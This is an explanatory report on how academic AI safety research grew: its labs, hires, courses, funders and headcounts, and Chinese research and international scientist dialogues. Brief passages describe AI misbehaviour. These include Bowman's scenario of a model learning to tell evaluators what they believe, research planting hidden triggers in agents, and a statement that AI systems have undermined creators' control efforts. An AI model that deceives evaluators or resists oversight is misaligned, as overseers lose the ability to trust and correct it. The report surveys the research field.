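His Algorithmic Alignment Group works on policy as well as algorithms. The 2025 papers listed in the group's *Research* include one on assistance games, which builds directly on the off-switch work. Others deal with the risks of open-weight models, the unreliability of tests for cultural values in language models, and how companies' choices affect the abuse of video deepfakes. Some of this work would count as ethics under a narrow definition of safety.

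David Krueger, who became an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021, was the most explicit of the three. On his Cambridge page, he expressed interest in any work that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI, including work outside machine learning. His topics included reward gaming, the alignment of large models, and "speculative concerns about more advanced future AI systems". Professors usually write these pages themselves, so the page isn't evidence that his colleagues shared his concern. They evidently didn't consider it disqualifying, though.

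David Krueger's university post also gave him little computing power. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* records that his group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state of the art, before a start-up grant in February 2021.

### Professors who came from other subjects

At Toronto, Roger Grosse was known for studying how neural networks learn, and David Duvenaud for his work on probabilistic models and networks based on differential equations. Neither was known mainly for safety work, though Duvenaud had helped organise the NeurIPS reliability workshop in 2016. Both later worked on alignment at Anthropic while keeping their Toronto posts.

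Carnegie Mellon recruited Vincent Conitzer, who had been a full professor at Duke since 2011 and worked on game theory and AI. He agreed to move in autumn 2022 and lead a new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Conitzer said independent AI systems interacted in few situations, but he worried that there would be many more such situations.

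Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, presents Vincent Conitzer as an ethicist and discusses bail decisions, organ transplants and self-driving cars, but never mentions safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, however, he gives the lab's work as an example of research relevant to existential safety. AI agents might be able to read each other's minds and run as identical copies, which human players in a game can't do. He argues that designing agents to be fundamentally unlike people could prevent some of the disasters that strategic behaviour otherwise produces. Whether his hiring in 2022 counts as a safety appointment therefore depends on which of the two descriptions is used.

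David Bau's case is similar, though he was a new professor. He was a former Google engineer who had returned to university for a doctorate, and he joined Northeastern in 2022 to study the inner workings of neural networks. In his job announcement, *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury*, Bau (2021) called this "a grand and fundamental research question with many practical implications" but didn't mention safety.

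Until late 2022, the titles on his list of talks were about images, creativity and model editing. In December 2022 he gave a keynote at the NeurIPS workshop that offered prizes for work related to existential risk. The following month he spoke to Harvard's alignment group, and in March 2023 he gave a talk on AI safety and the need for shared national computing. By then safety researchers had a strong interest in his research question, which had hardly changed.

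*David Bau, Ph.D* lists 11 doctoral students and seven postdoctoral researchers, one of them due to arrive in October 2026. Bau directs a $9 million National Science Foundation project that lets academics run experiments inside models too large for their own machines. Most university groups have no other way to study the internals of a model with a trillion parameters.

### The Alignment Research Group at New York University

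Sam Bowman was already an established researcher in natural-language processing when he started New York University's Alignment Research Group in 2022. He gave his reasons in the founding post on the NYU website. Models had reached human level on most of the language tests that researchers considered credible in 2018 or 2019, and the progress had come largely by accident. GPT-3, for example, could reason step by step, though nobody had designed it to. He thought another decade or so of progress at that rate could plausibly produce human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning.

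Bowman argued that such systems would be dangerous if they were both competent and too opaque for people to check their reasoning. In his example of how training could then go wrong, developers reward a model for answers they judge to be true. A model with little information about its situation will probably learn to give true answers. One with information about who is judging it may instead learn to give whatever answers its developers believe, which earns the same reward. The two models would behave identically until the developers were mistaken about something.

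He admitted that the models of 2022 didn't understand their situation this well, which made the problem hard to study by experiment. That has changed, because models now often recognise when someone is testing them. He also expected people to build agents that write, carry out and revise plans, and they soon did.

About a dozen researchers joined at the start. Bowman acknowledged that this committed the university to little, writing that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He meant the new label to signal that he and the others would choose their research with these risks in mind, though not all of them had to agree with his argument.

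Their early projects all used large language models:

- **Oversight with AI help.** People would use one AI system to check another, for instance by having two models debate a question in front of a human judge. Others had proposed such schemes, but few had tried them.
- **"Sandwiching" experiments.** People try to solve a task with an unreliable model that knows something they don't. For instance, people with no medical training might answer medical questions with a chatbot's help, and doctors would then mark the answers.
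- **Honesty on harder questions.** If developers train a model to be truthful about simple things, will it remain truthful about difficult ones?
- **Stated and actual reasoning.** How far can a model's written explanation differ from what really produced its answer?

Jacob Pfau, one of the doctoral students, worked on honesty in language models. According to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*, he tried to demonstrate cases where models fail to generalise honestly, and was interested in whether training gives them reasons to deceive.

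Bowman was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he announced the group. According to an NYU profile, he was on leave from 2022 to at least 2025 and spent most of his time on a research group at the company. He continued to advise research at the university but took no new students. He now says he led the Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024.

The group continued after Bowman stopped leading it. In July 2026, NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had given the group $25,000 and a place in a new alliance of outside researchers who test AI systems. The announcement still lists Bowman as a leader, along with the computer scientists He He and Mengye Ren. Most likely, Ren and He run the group, and the university included Bowman because he formally keeps his post.

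Shi Feng, a postdoctoral researcher whom Bowman and He supervised together, became an assistant professor at George Washington University and started his own group on language-model safety. Not all of He's trainees worked on safety. The three doctoral students she supervised or co-supervised who finished in 2024 went to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while her three former postdoctoral researchers all got faculty posts. These numbers are small, but Bau's group shows a similar mixture, with one former postdoctoral researcher now a professor at Boston University, one at Anthropic and one at the start-up World Labs.

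### Hires since 2024

After about three years at Cambridge, Krueger moved in 2024 to the Université de Montréal, where he had trained. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor there in "Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI" but describes his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction.

Several of the newer appointments are in interpretability. Boston University has announced that Naomi Saphra will start as an assistant professor in 2026, with the single goal of understanding completely how language models learn. A notice from the Kempner Institute, the Harvard centre Saphra was leaving, mentions work on predicting which problems a model will struggle with from how it represents concepts. Neither announcement describes this as safety research, though a narrow count of safety papers would probably include much of it.

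An assistant professor in New York University's psychology department studies human moral judgement and AI safety, and also works part-time at Google DeepMind. Lukas Galke Poech is setting up the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab at the University of Southern Denmark, according to the lab's *Team* page.

Professors name their own laboratories, but departments choose the titles of posts, and none of the appointments described here has AI safety in its official title. Departments have been willing to hire people who work on safety, usually as computer scientists or statisticians who must also satisfy colleagues in those subjects. This is more cautious than creating a chair in AI safety, but the acceptance may last longer, because these professors can teach the ordinary curriculum and would still be useful if the topic went out of fashion.

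### Professors with two jobs

Academics were moving between universities and AI companies before safety became popular. Pieter Abbeel, a founding member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, according to CHAI's *Our People*. In 2024 his colleague Anca Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

Governments and nonprofits also recruit from the same small group. Krueger was a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, and helped to start it in 2023 while still at Cambridge. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to organise the public against the risks of AI. Steinhardt became chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, while remaining an associate professor at Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*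 (2025). A 2025 estimate put Transluce at 15 staff and his Berkeley group at nine.

These moves make sense for the professors. Anthropic can give Bowman access to its strongest models and enough computing power to study them, and a government institute can use research within weeks. But the universities lose supervisors for their students. A professor who takes no students during three years of leave might otherwise have taken on several, and each would have needed about five years to train. Outside jobs also make it harder to find academics who can judge a company's safety claims and haven't worked for it.

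Students leave too, such as Adam Gleave, who finished his doctorate at the Berkeley centre in 2023 and runs FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. But researchers from the centre have also joined other departments. Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral researcher at the centre from 2017 to 2021, became an assistant professor at Oregon State.

### Courses

Berkeley was also early to teach AI safety. In autumn 2018, a year before Steinhardt arrived, Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, who were already at Berkeley, taught a graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence.

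By the mid-2020s courses had begun to specialise. Conitzer's lab, FOCAL, lists a course from spring 2025 on the foundations of cooperative AI that is somewhat broader than the lab's own research. Stanford had a course on mechanistic interpretability by May 2026, when Bau gave a guest lecture. At Harvard in autumn 2025, Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a more general graduate course on AI safety. It covered how developers train language models, how attackers get past safeguards, interpretability, deceptive behaviour and the economic effects of AI. A course in 2018 would have included much more theory about idealised agents.

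A course like these needs one willing professor and a free slot in the timetable. Making safety compulsory for every computer science student would be a much bigger step, because something else would have to be dropped from the curriculum. Conitzer has also said that ethics is difficult to teach to programmers because high-level principles clash with the precision they need for their code. The same difficulty applies to parts of safety.

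Catalogues rarely show how many students took a course, so the number who have studied AI safety for credit is unknown. Many learn about it outside their degree programs. Between January 2023 and November 2025, for example, Bau spoke at half a dozen meetings and retreats for people interested in AI safety at Harvard and MIT.

### How many safety academics are there?

Nobody has published a full census of safety faculty. The best-known headcount, from 2025, counts staff at organisations. By its estimate, about 620 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and nearly 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

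University groups account for about 130 of the 620, or roughly a fifth. These are the largest.

| University group | Estimated full-time researchers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 |
| David Krueger's group | 15 |
| David Bau's group, Northeastern | 12 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group, MIT | 10 |
| Sharon Li's group, Wisconsin–Madison | 10 |
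| Yaodong Yang's group, Peking University | 10 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group, Berkeley | 9 |
| Vincent Conitzer's group, Carnegie Mellon | 8 |

The list is rough. It places Krueger at Cambridge a year after he left, dates his group and Steinhardt's to 2016, when both men were doctoral students, and records Bowman's group as closed. It omits Grosse and Duvenaud. It also overstates how many people work on AI safety at some centres. The policy list gives a figure of 25 people for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of advanced AI.

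The headcount's omissions probably matter more. From 2022 to 2025 the estimated number of technical safety researchers doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose more than 15-fold. The specialists can't have become seven times as productive, so most of the extra papers must have come from people the headcount leaves out, such as a professor who calls herself a language-model researcher and spends half her time on alignment. One academic objected that the headcount also misses colleagues who work almost entirely on safety but don't use the label.

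Counting professors by their affiliations would create the opposite problem. The Berkeley centre's faculty list includes Emma Pierson, who works on inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who uses AI to study public health. A narrow definition of safety would exclude most of their research. The list is also out of date in places, and still says that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo will move to Princeton in July 2018.

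## Who paid for the growth, and what was built after 2023?

In the 2026 count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, more than any other philanthropic funder. It paid for Berkeley's centre in 2016 and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, is second with 10 papers, followed by the Future of Life Institute with 8.

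Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text was available. An acknowledgement doesn't show the size of a grant, which could have paid for a summer's computing or a student's whole doctorate. The comparison also covers only philanthropists, so it can't show whether they paid for more of this research than taxpayers did.

The share of safety papers with a recorded link to a specialist safety organisation, company safety effort or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). Because there were so few papers in 2019, one more or one fewer with such a link would have changed that year's share by 11 percentage points.

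Money set aside for safety therefore probably did not pay directly for most of the boom, though it may still have made a big difference indirectly. For example, Open Philanthropy partly funded Dylan Hadfield-Menell's work on *The Off-Switch Game*, and he now supervises students at MIT. If ordinary university funds pay for their research, the count will show no link. Some of the links it does show are not grants. In the count, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had the leading role in 48 papers, more than any other organisation tracked. Other papers qualified because an author worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

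### Public money, with donors behind it

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on keeping machine-learning systems safe. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. HigherGov, a database of government funding, lists an expected budget of $20 million.

Private donors funded part of this public programme, which NSF ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the expected budget, for NSF to pass on to researchers. The rules barred employees of either donor from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

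NSF announced awards totaling $10.9 million to 11 projects (Cooper, 2024). The average was about $1 million, several times the average in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. The arrangement let the donors offer researchers a credential they could not easily buy elsewhere, because an NSF grant carries weight with hiring and tenure committees that have never heard of Open Philanthropy.

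Britain's main programme also mixes public and private money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for grant applicants, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the fund's backers. Their individual contributions are not public, so it is impossible to tell how much comes from British taxpayers and how much from companies whose models the researchers may study.

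Canada joined the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs a programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, to four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each project can receive up to $165,000 a year, so the money would last about 18 months if all four took the maximum.

The newest American programme, AI Forge, has a military purpose. NSF runs it with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to support university-led work on interpretability, adversarial robustness and control (using untrusted models safely). NSF's *AI Forge* describes the goal as AI that is more reliable in high-stakes uses, understandable to its operators and "secure in contested environments". Such AI could appeal both to the military and to people who fear losing control of AI.

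DARPA planned projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Officials chose the problems at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. Second-round abstracts were due on 6 November 2026, and second-round awards are about $1.5 million for one year.

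AI Forge could change what academics study more than one would expect from its budget. The main conferences have published very few papers on control, so a few well-funded groups could noticeably enlarge the subject. But a one-year award suits a professor who already has a team, because it can't support a new doctoral student through a five-year degree.

### Companies and wealthy donors

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply, and graduate students could win one-year fellowships worth $150,000. Five months later, OpenAI dissolved the team that had created the programme.

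The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million from leading developers and philanthropists. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from over 100 proposals, including one at the University of Illinois on the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer and one at Toronto on how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents. By November 2026 the fund had announced no new grants that year and seemed to be winding down, according to Manifund.

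Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, aims more clearly at academics. In February 2025 it chose 27 safety projects for a $10 million programme, or about $370,000 each. Ohio State's *Event Recap* records a $500,000 award to three of the university's researchers for AI safety and $92,364 to another for work on making language models safer during use.

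In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. In another call for proposals, it joined Google DeepMind and others in offering up to $10 million in total for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents. But Manifund found that Schmidt Sciences had named no winners from its 2026 safety calls by 1 November, although it had promised some decisions by the summer. The head of its safety programme had left in July for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

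| Source of money | What one project can expect |
|---|---|
| NSF's 2023 call | About $1 million on average |
| Canada's part of the Alignment Project | Up to $165,000 a year |
| AI Forge, second round | About $1.5 million for one year |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | About $370,000 on average |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners, multi-agent safety, 2026 | Up to $1 million over one to two years |

Companies also donate computing power. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That figure is Nvidia's own valuation, and the computing probably costs the company less to provide. Still, academics who want to experiment on large models may need computing power more than cash.

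Some smaller funders have closed or cut back. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year up to 2024, but its public records show only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. A new fund has replaced it. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses them. These two funders ranked next after Open Philanthropy in the papers' acknowledgements, so conference papers may soon depend even more on one philanthropist.

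### Bigger grants, mostly outside universities

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the total for 2026 on course to exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is hurrying mainly because it thinks AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years. It also expects other donors to enter the field, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well.

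The biggest grants it describes went to organisations outside universities:

| Recipient | Work | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Alignment and control | Over $70 million over two years |
| Epoch AI | Measuring AI progress | $68 million over three years |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | Mathematics for AI safety | $10 million to start |

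Professors still receive grants, but usually much smaller ones. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announces $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable. The grant to Resolution is almost 390 times as large.

A funder that wants to move quickly has reasons to prefer independent organisations. Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to pay salaries that compete with those at AI companies, which is hard under a university's pay scales. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Bostrom's institute, by contrast, had struggled to get even approved money through Oxford's administration.

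Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can calculate the universities' share of its spending, because its public database leaves out some of the largest grants. But total funding for AI safety could easily grow much faster than funding for safety work at universities. Some of the new organisations will also compete with universities for staff.

Coefficient Giving's dominance among donors appears to be shrinking. It accounts for about 70% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists, but only about 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. Both percentages are rough because money that passes from one funder to another is sometimes counted twice. Manifund's 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. By the beginning of November, the foundation had no way for safety researchers to apply and had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, its name for this area.

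### New York's centre for testing AI

On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The centre will connect more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions around the state. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), they will develop tools and standards for judging the most advanced AI models and test those models independently of the companies that make them. They will share the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project for researchers in New York.

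Some tests will check whether people can manipulate a system and whether it produces dangerous results or compromises privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre also plans to recruit nationally in subjects including the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification, hardware security, interpretability and alignment. It will also use AI for research in medicine and other sciences, so not all of its work will be about safety.

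The money comes from donors, who gave $30 million, and from the State University of New York (SUNY), which put in $25 million. The state will also help pay to build and run it. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donors and also chairs Empire AI's board.

The initial $55 million is about ten times Open Philanthropy's first grant to Berkeley, and it is for a different purpose.

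| | Berkeley, 2016 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Establish AI safety as a field of research | Test advanced models and give the state evidence |
| Early focus | How machines could learn what people want | Whether existing models are safe and secure |
| Main backer | A foundation worried about advanced AI | Donors led by a graduate, and the state |
| Researchers | Stuart Russell and a small group of colleagues | More than 80 across the state |

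In 2016 Russell's group had to persuade computer scientists that the problem was worth studying. Ten years later, New York could take that for granted and build a centre to check products that millions of people use. Hochul defended the centre by saying the stakes were too high to "simply take AI companies at their word". A politician can make that argument, and a professor can join the centre, without any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

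SUNY calls the New York centre the first independent AI research centre at any public university in the United States. Berkeley is also a public university, so the claim depends heavily on what "independent" means. The New York centre differs mainly in its closer connection to government. From 1 January 2027, the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers covered by the law must also report critical incidents within 72 hours. At the state's request, the centre will help the office that administers the law.

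Leaving scientists at their own universities avoids the problem that ruined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which needed one faculty's permission to hire. It also makes the centre easy to overestimate, because a security researcher at Cornell can join the statewide network without changing their research. The two interim directors already have demanding jobs, Greg Morrisett as dean of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing as Columbia's head of research. Keswani (2026) reports in the student newspaper *Columbia Daily Spectator* that Wing hopes AI "will do no harm".

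Access could be a bigger obstacle. Empire AI's computers can run open-weight models, but the strongest models run on companies' machines. Outsiders can test how those models answer questions, but they need the companies' cooperation to examine the internals or to try a model before its release. The new law will give the centre useful documents to check, but they won't replace access to the models.

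New centres for AI ethics are opening as well, so universities can evidently find donors for that subject as well as for AI safety. In June 2026 Boston College announced the Krantz Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Humanity, which will draw on the university's Jesuit teaching (Bergen, 2026, *BC To Launch New Krantz Institute for AI, Ethics, and Humanity*).

### Did donors shape the field?

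Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. In the Techdirt article *2023*, Weiss-Blatt called them a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and estimated that effective altruists had given them half a billion dollars since 2014. By November 2025 the estimate had risen to more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traced much of the money to a few people, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has used this research to argue that a small network manufactured public fear of AI, an accusation that Open Philanthropy rejected.

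Critics on the left also object to the network. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists talk about helping distant strangers but increasingly give their money to one another.

The critics are right that the circle is small. Tallinn provided about $34 million of the money recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Moskovitz about $29 million. Both also support Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme, so several funders that seem separate are partly distributing the same two people's money. Andrew Critch of Berkeley sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The company consults Berkeley's centre, among other outside organisations, about disputed grants, though their opinions aren't binding.

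But Weiss-Blatt's map mainly covers think tanks, campaign groups and nonprofits, and the case is weaker for universities. If donors worried about extinction had dictated what academics study, there would probably be many papers on deception, control and biological risks. Those topics, together with tests for dangerous capabilities, make up less than 5% of safety papers at the main conferences. The timing also fits poorly, because safety's share of papers jumped between the 2023 and 2024 conferences, while Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety doubled only in 2025. Chatbots and open-weight models better explain the jump in safety's share.

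Donors had much more influence on the early field. They paid for the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, the 2015 competition and most of the Berkeley centre. Without that money, fewer people would have been ready to supervise students when interest grew. Donors also helped NSF start a programme it might not have created alone. The fact that a few people had this much influence isn't evidence that the research they paid for is wrong, since reviewers can check an experiment whoever funded it. But reviewers have more difficulty noticing the questions that nobody funded.

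The influence of AI companies may now deserve more attention than that of effective altruists. Companies help pay for the Alignment Project and helped choose AI Forge's problems. An academic who hopes for another grant, or for access to a company's model, has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the company.

The two kinds of money are also becoming harder to separate. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that their wealth depends heavily on AI (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). Employees who became rich at AI companies are also expected to donate. In September, Stan reported that the next wave of safety funding depended on two companies listing their shares (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic has since done so.

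Funders have tried to limit the conflict of interest. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it normally gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from companies its policy grants might affect. That practice doesn't cover shares that Coefficient Giving's donors own personally. The Astralis Foundation, a newer funder based in Britain and Sweden, goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

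This dependence also makes the funding fragile. In October 2026 Chen asked a few people with relevant experience how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Professors would keep their salaries after such a crash, but many of their students and much of their computing depend on grants.

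## How far has this spread beyond North America and Britain?

Chinese universities now publish a lot of AI safety research, and their output began to rise at about the same time as everyone else's. Universities in continental Europe and Singapore have safety researchers too. But "safety" doesn't mean quite the same thing everywhere. In China, official safety tests also cover public morality.

### Papers by country

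ETO also breaks its broad count of safety articles down by country, and an article with authors in two countries counts for both.

| Authors from | Share of safety articles, 2018–2023 | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 44% |
| Europe | 18% | 17% |
| China | 12% | 18% |

The United States and China lead, followed by Britain, Germany and Canada. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most articles. Tsinghua University in Beijing came fifth and was the only top-ten institution outside the United States. When institutions are ranked by most-cited articles, Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also make the top ten.

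China's 12% is probably too low, because ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese. The omission may matter less for machine learning, where ambitious researchers write in English, than for law and policy. In the English-language data, Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI research overall.

ETO's estimate of the American share fell from 40% (2017–2022) to 30% (2018–2023) and then to 21% (2019–2024). Changes to the database must account for much of the drop. The 30% share implies about 13,500 American articles, but the newest release lists only 11,829 for 2019–2024, although researchers kept publishing more. The order of the countries is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

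The data also has a large gap. At least 40% of the articles in the table's first column had no recorded author in the United States, Europe or China. Some came from other countries, such as Canada, and others lack information about where their authors worked.

### China

Concern about advanced AI in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most of the technical research came later. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, has counted that research since April 2023. The first two figures below come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The last two come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which cites a later Concordia count.

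| Period | Chinese papers on frontier AI safety per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

By Concordia's count, China's monthly output of safety papers rose more than ninefold in about three years. Growth was similar at the three main machine-learning conferences, which accepted about ten times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2023. The comparison is rough, because single months can be unusual and Concordia may have become better at finding papers. Still, the first big increase in China came in late 2023, when researchers elsewhere were also turning to language models.

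Concordia's definition includes preprints, but only those about large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research, so it excludes most work on image classifiers.

In its May 2024 report, Concordia also identified 11 key research groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed a member listed among the last two or three authors, who are usually the senior ones, on at least three of these papers. Eight of the 11 had a leading researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who ranked among the most-cited 2% in their field. These honours show that established scientists had taken up the subject, though many probably earned them for other work.

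At Tsinghua, one group worked with the company RealAI to test whether altered images could fool Google's Bard chatbot and a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. This work directly continued research on adversarial examples. The group also set up a team of chatbots to attack systems made of several AI agents. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong's group studied how a small model can correct a stronger model's answers. Another Peking team, with researchers from WeChat, planted hidden triggers in agents that shop online or use software tools, and found that the attacks often worked.

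The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory focused more on tests. One of its benchmarks covers biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The laboratory also rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to see whether a model's safety training still worked. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of the most capable models, along with results of its own evaluations (AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Concordia was the laboratory's partner, so it is not a detached observer of Chinese research.

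Alignment was the most popular topic in Concordia's count and interpretability was rare, whereas interpretability is the largest topic at the main conferences. Part of the difference arises because Concordia's definition excludes work on small models, whose internals researchers often study.

By 2026 much of the attention in China had moved to agents. Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group published a security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities helped find and patch a flaw in the agent (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). This work is mostly computer security. Other Chinese researchers have tried to measure the risk of agents copying themselves, which is much closer to loss of control (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

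China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. AI Frontiers reports that it mainly takes part in international discussions and cannot yet do much research. Universities and state laboratories therefore still do most of the work. It is unclear who funds that work, and EconoTimes notes that broad donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers.

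### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell to convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Four more have followed. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, organises the meetings, and each has produced a joint statement.

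The first four lists of names in the table come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the last from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Professors at Chinese institutions who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
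| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Yang Yaodong | "Red lines" that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Yang, Tang Jie, He Tianxing | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on checking them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Xue, He, Xu Wei, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong | Compulsory safety evaluations, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
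| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang, among others | Joint defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons |

Zhang may belong in the Venice row too, because *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the nonprofit FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory.

The Beijing statement was the broadest. Its signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed it. Two years later, ByteDance employees helped to organise ICLR's workshop on recursive self-improvement. The prohibition might not cover research that people closely supervise, but the statement evidently didn't make the subject taboo.

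In Shanghai, the scientists were mainly concerned with deception. They declared that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

At the London meeting, the signatories turned to misuse. They expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously had. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal agreement because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. The full text, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, also lists measures against biological attacks, such as compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

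One of these requests is especially awkward for China, because Chinese companies release some of their best models with open weights. The signatories wanted developers of such models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

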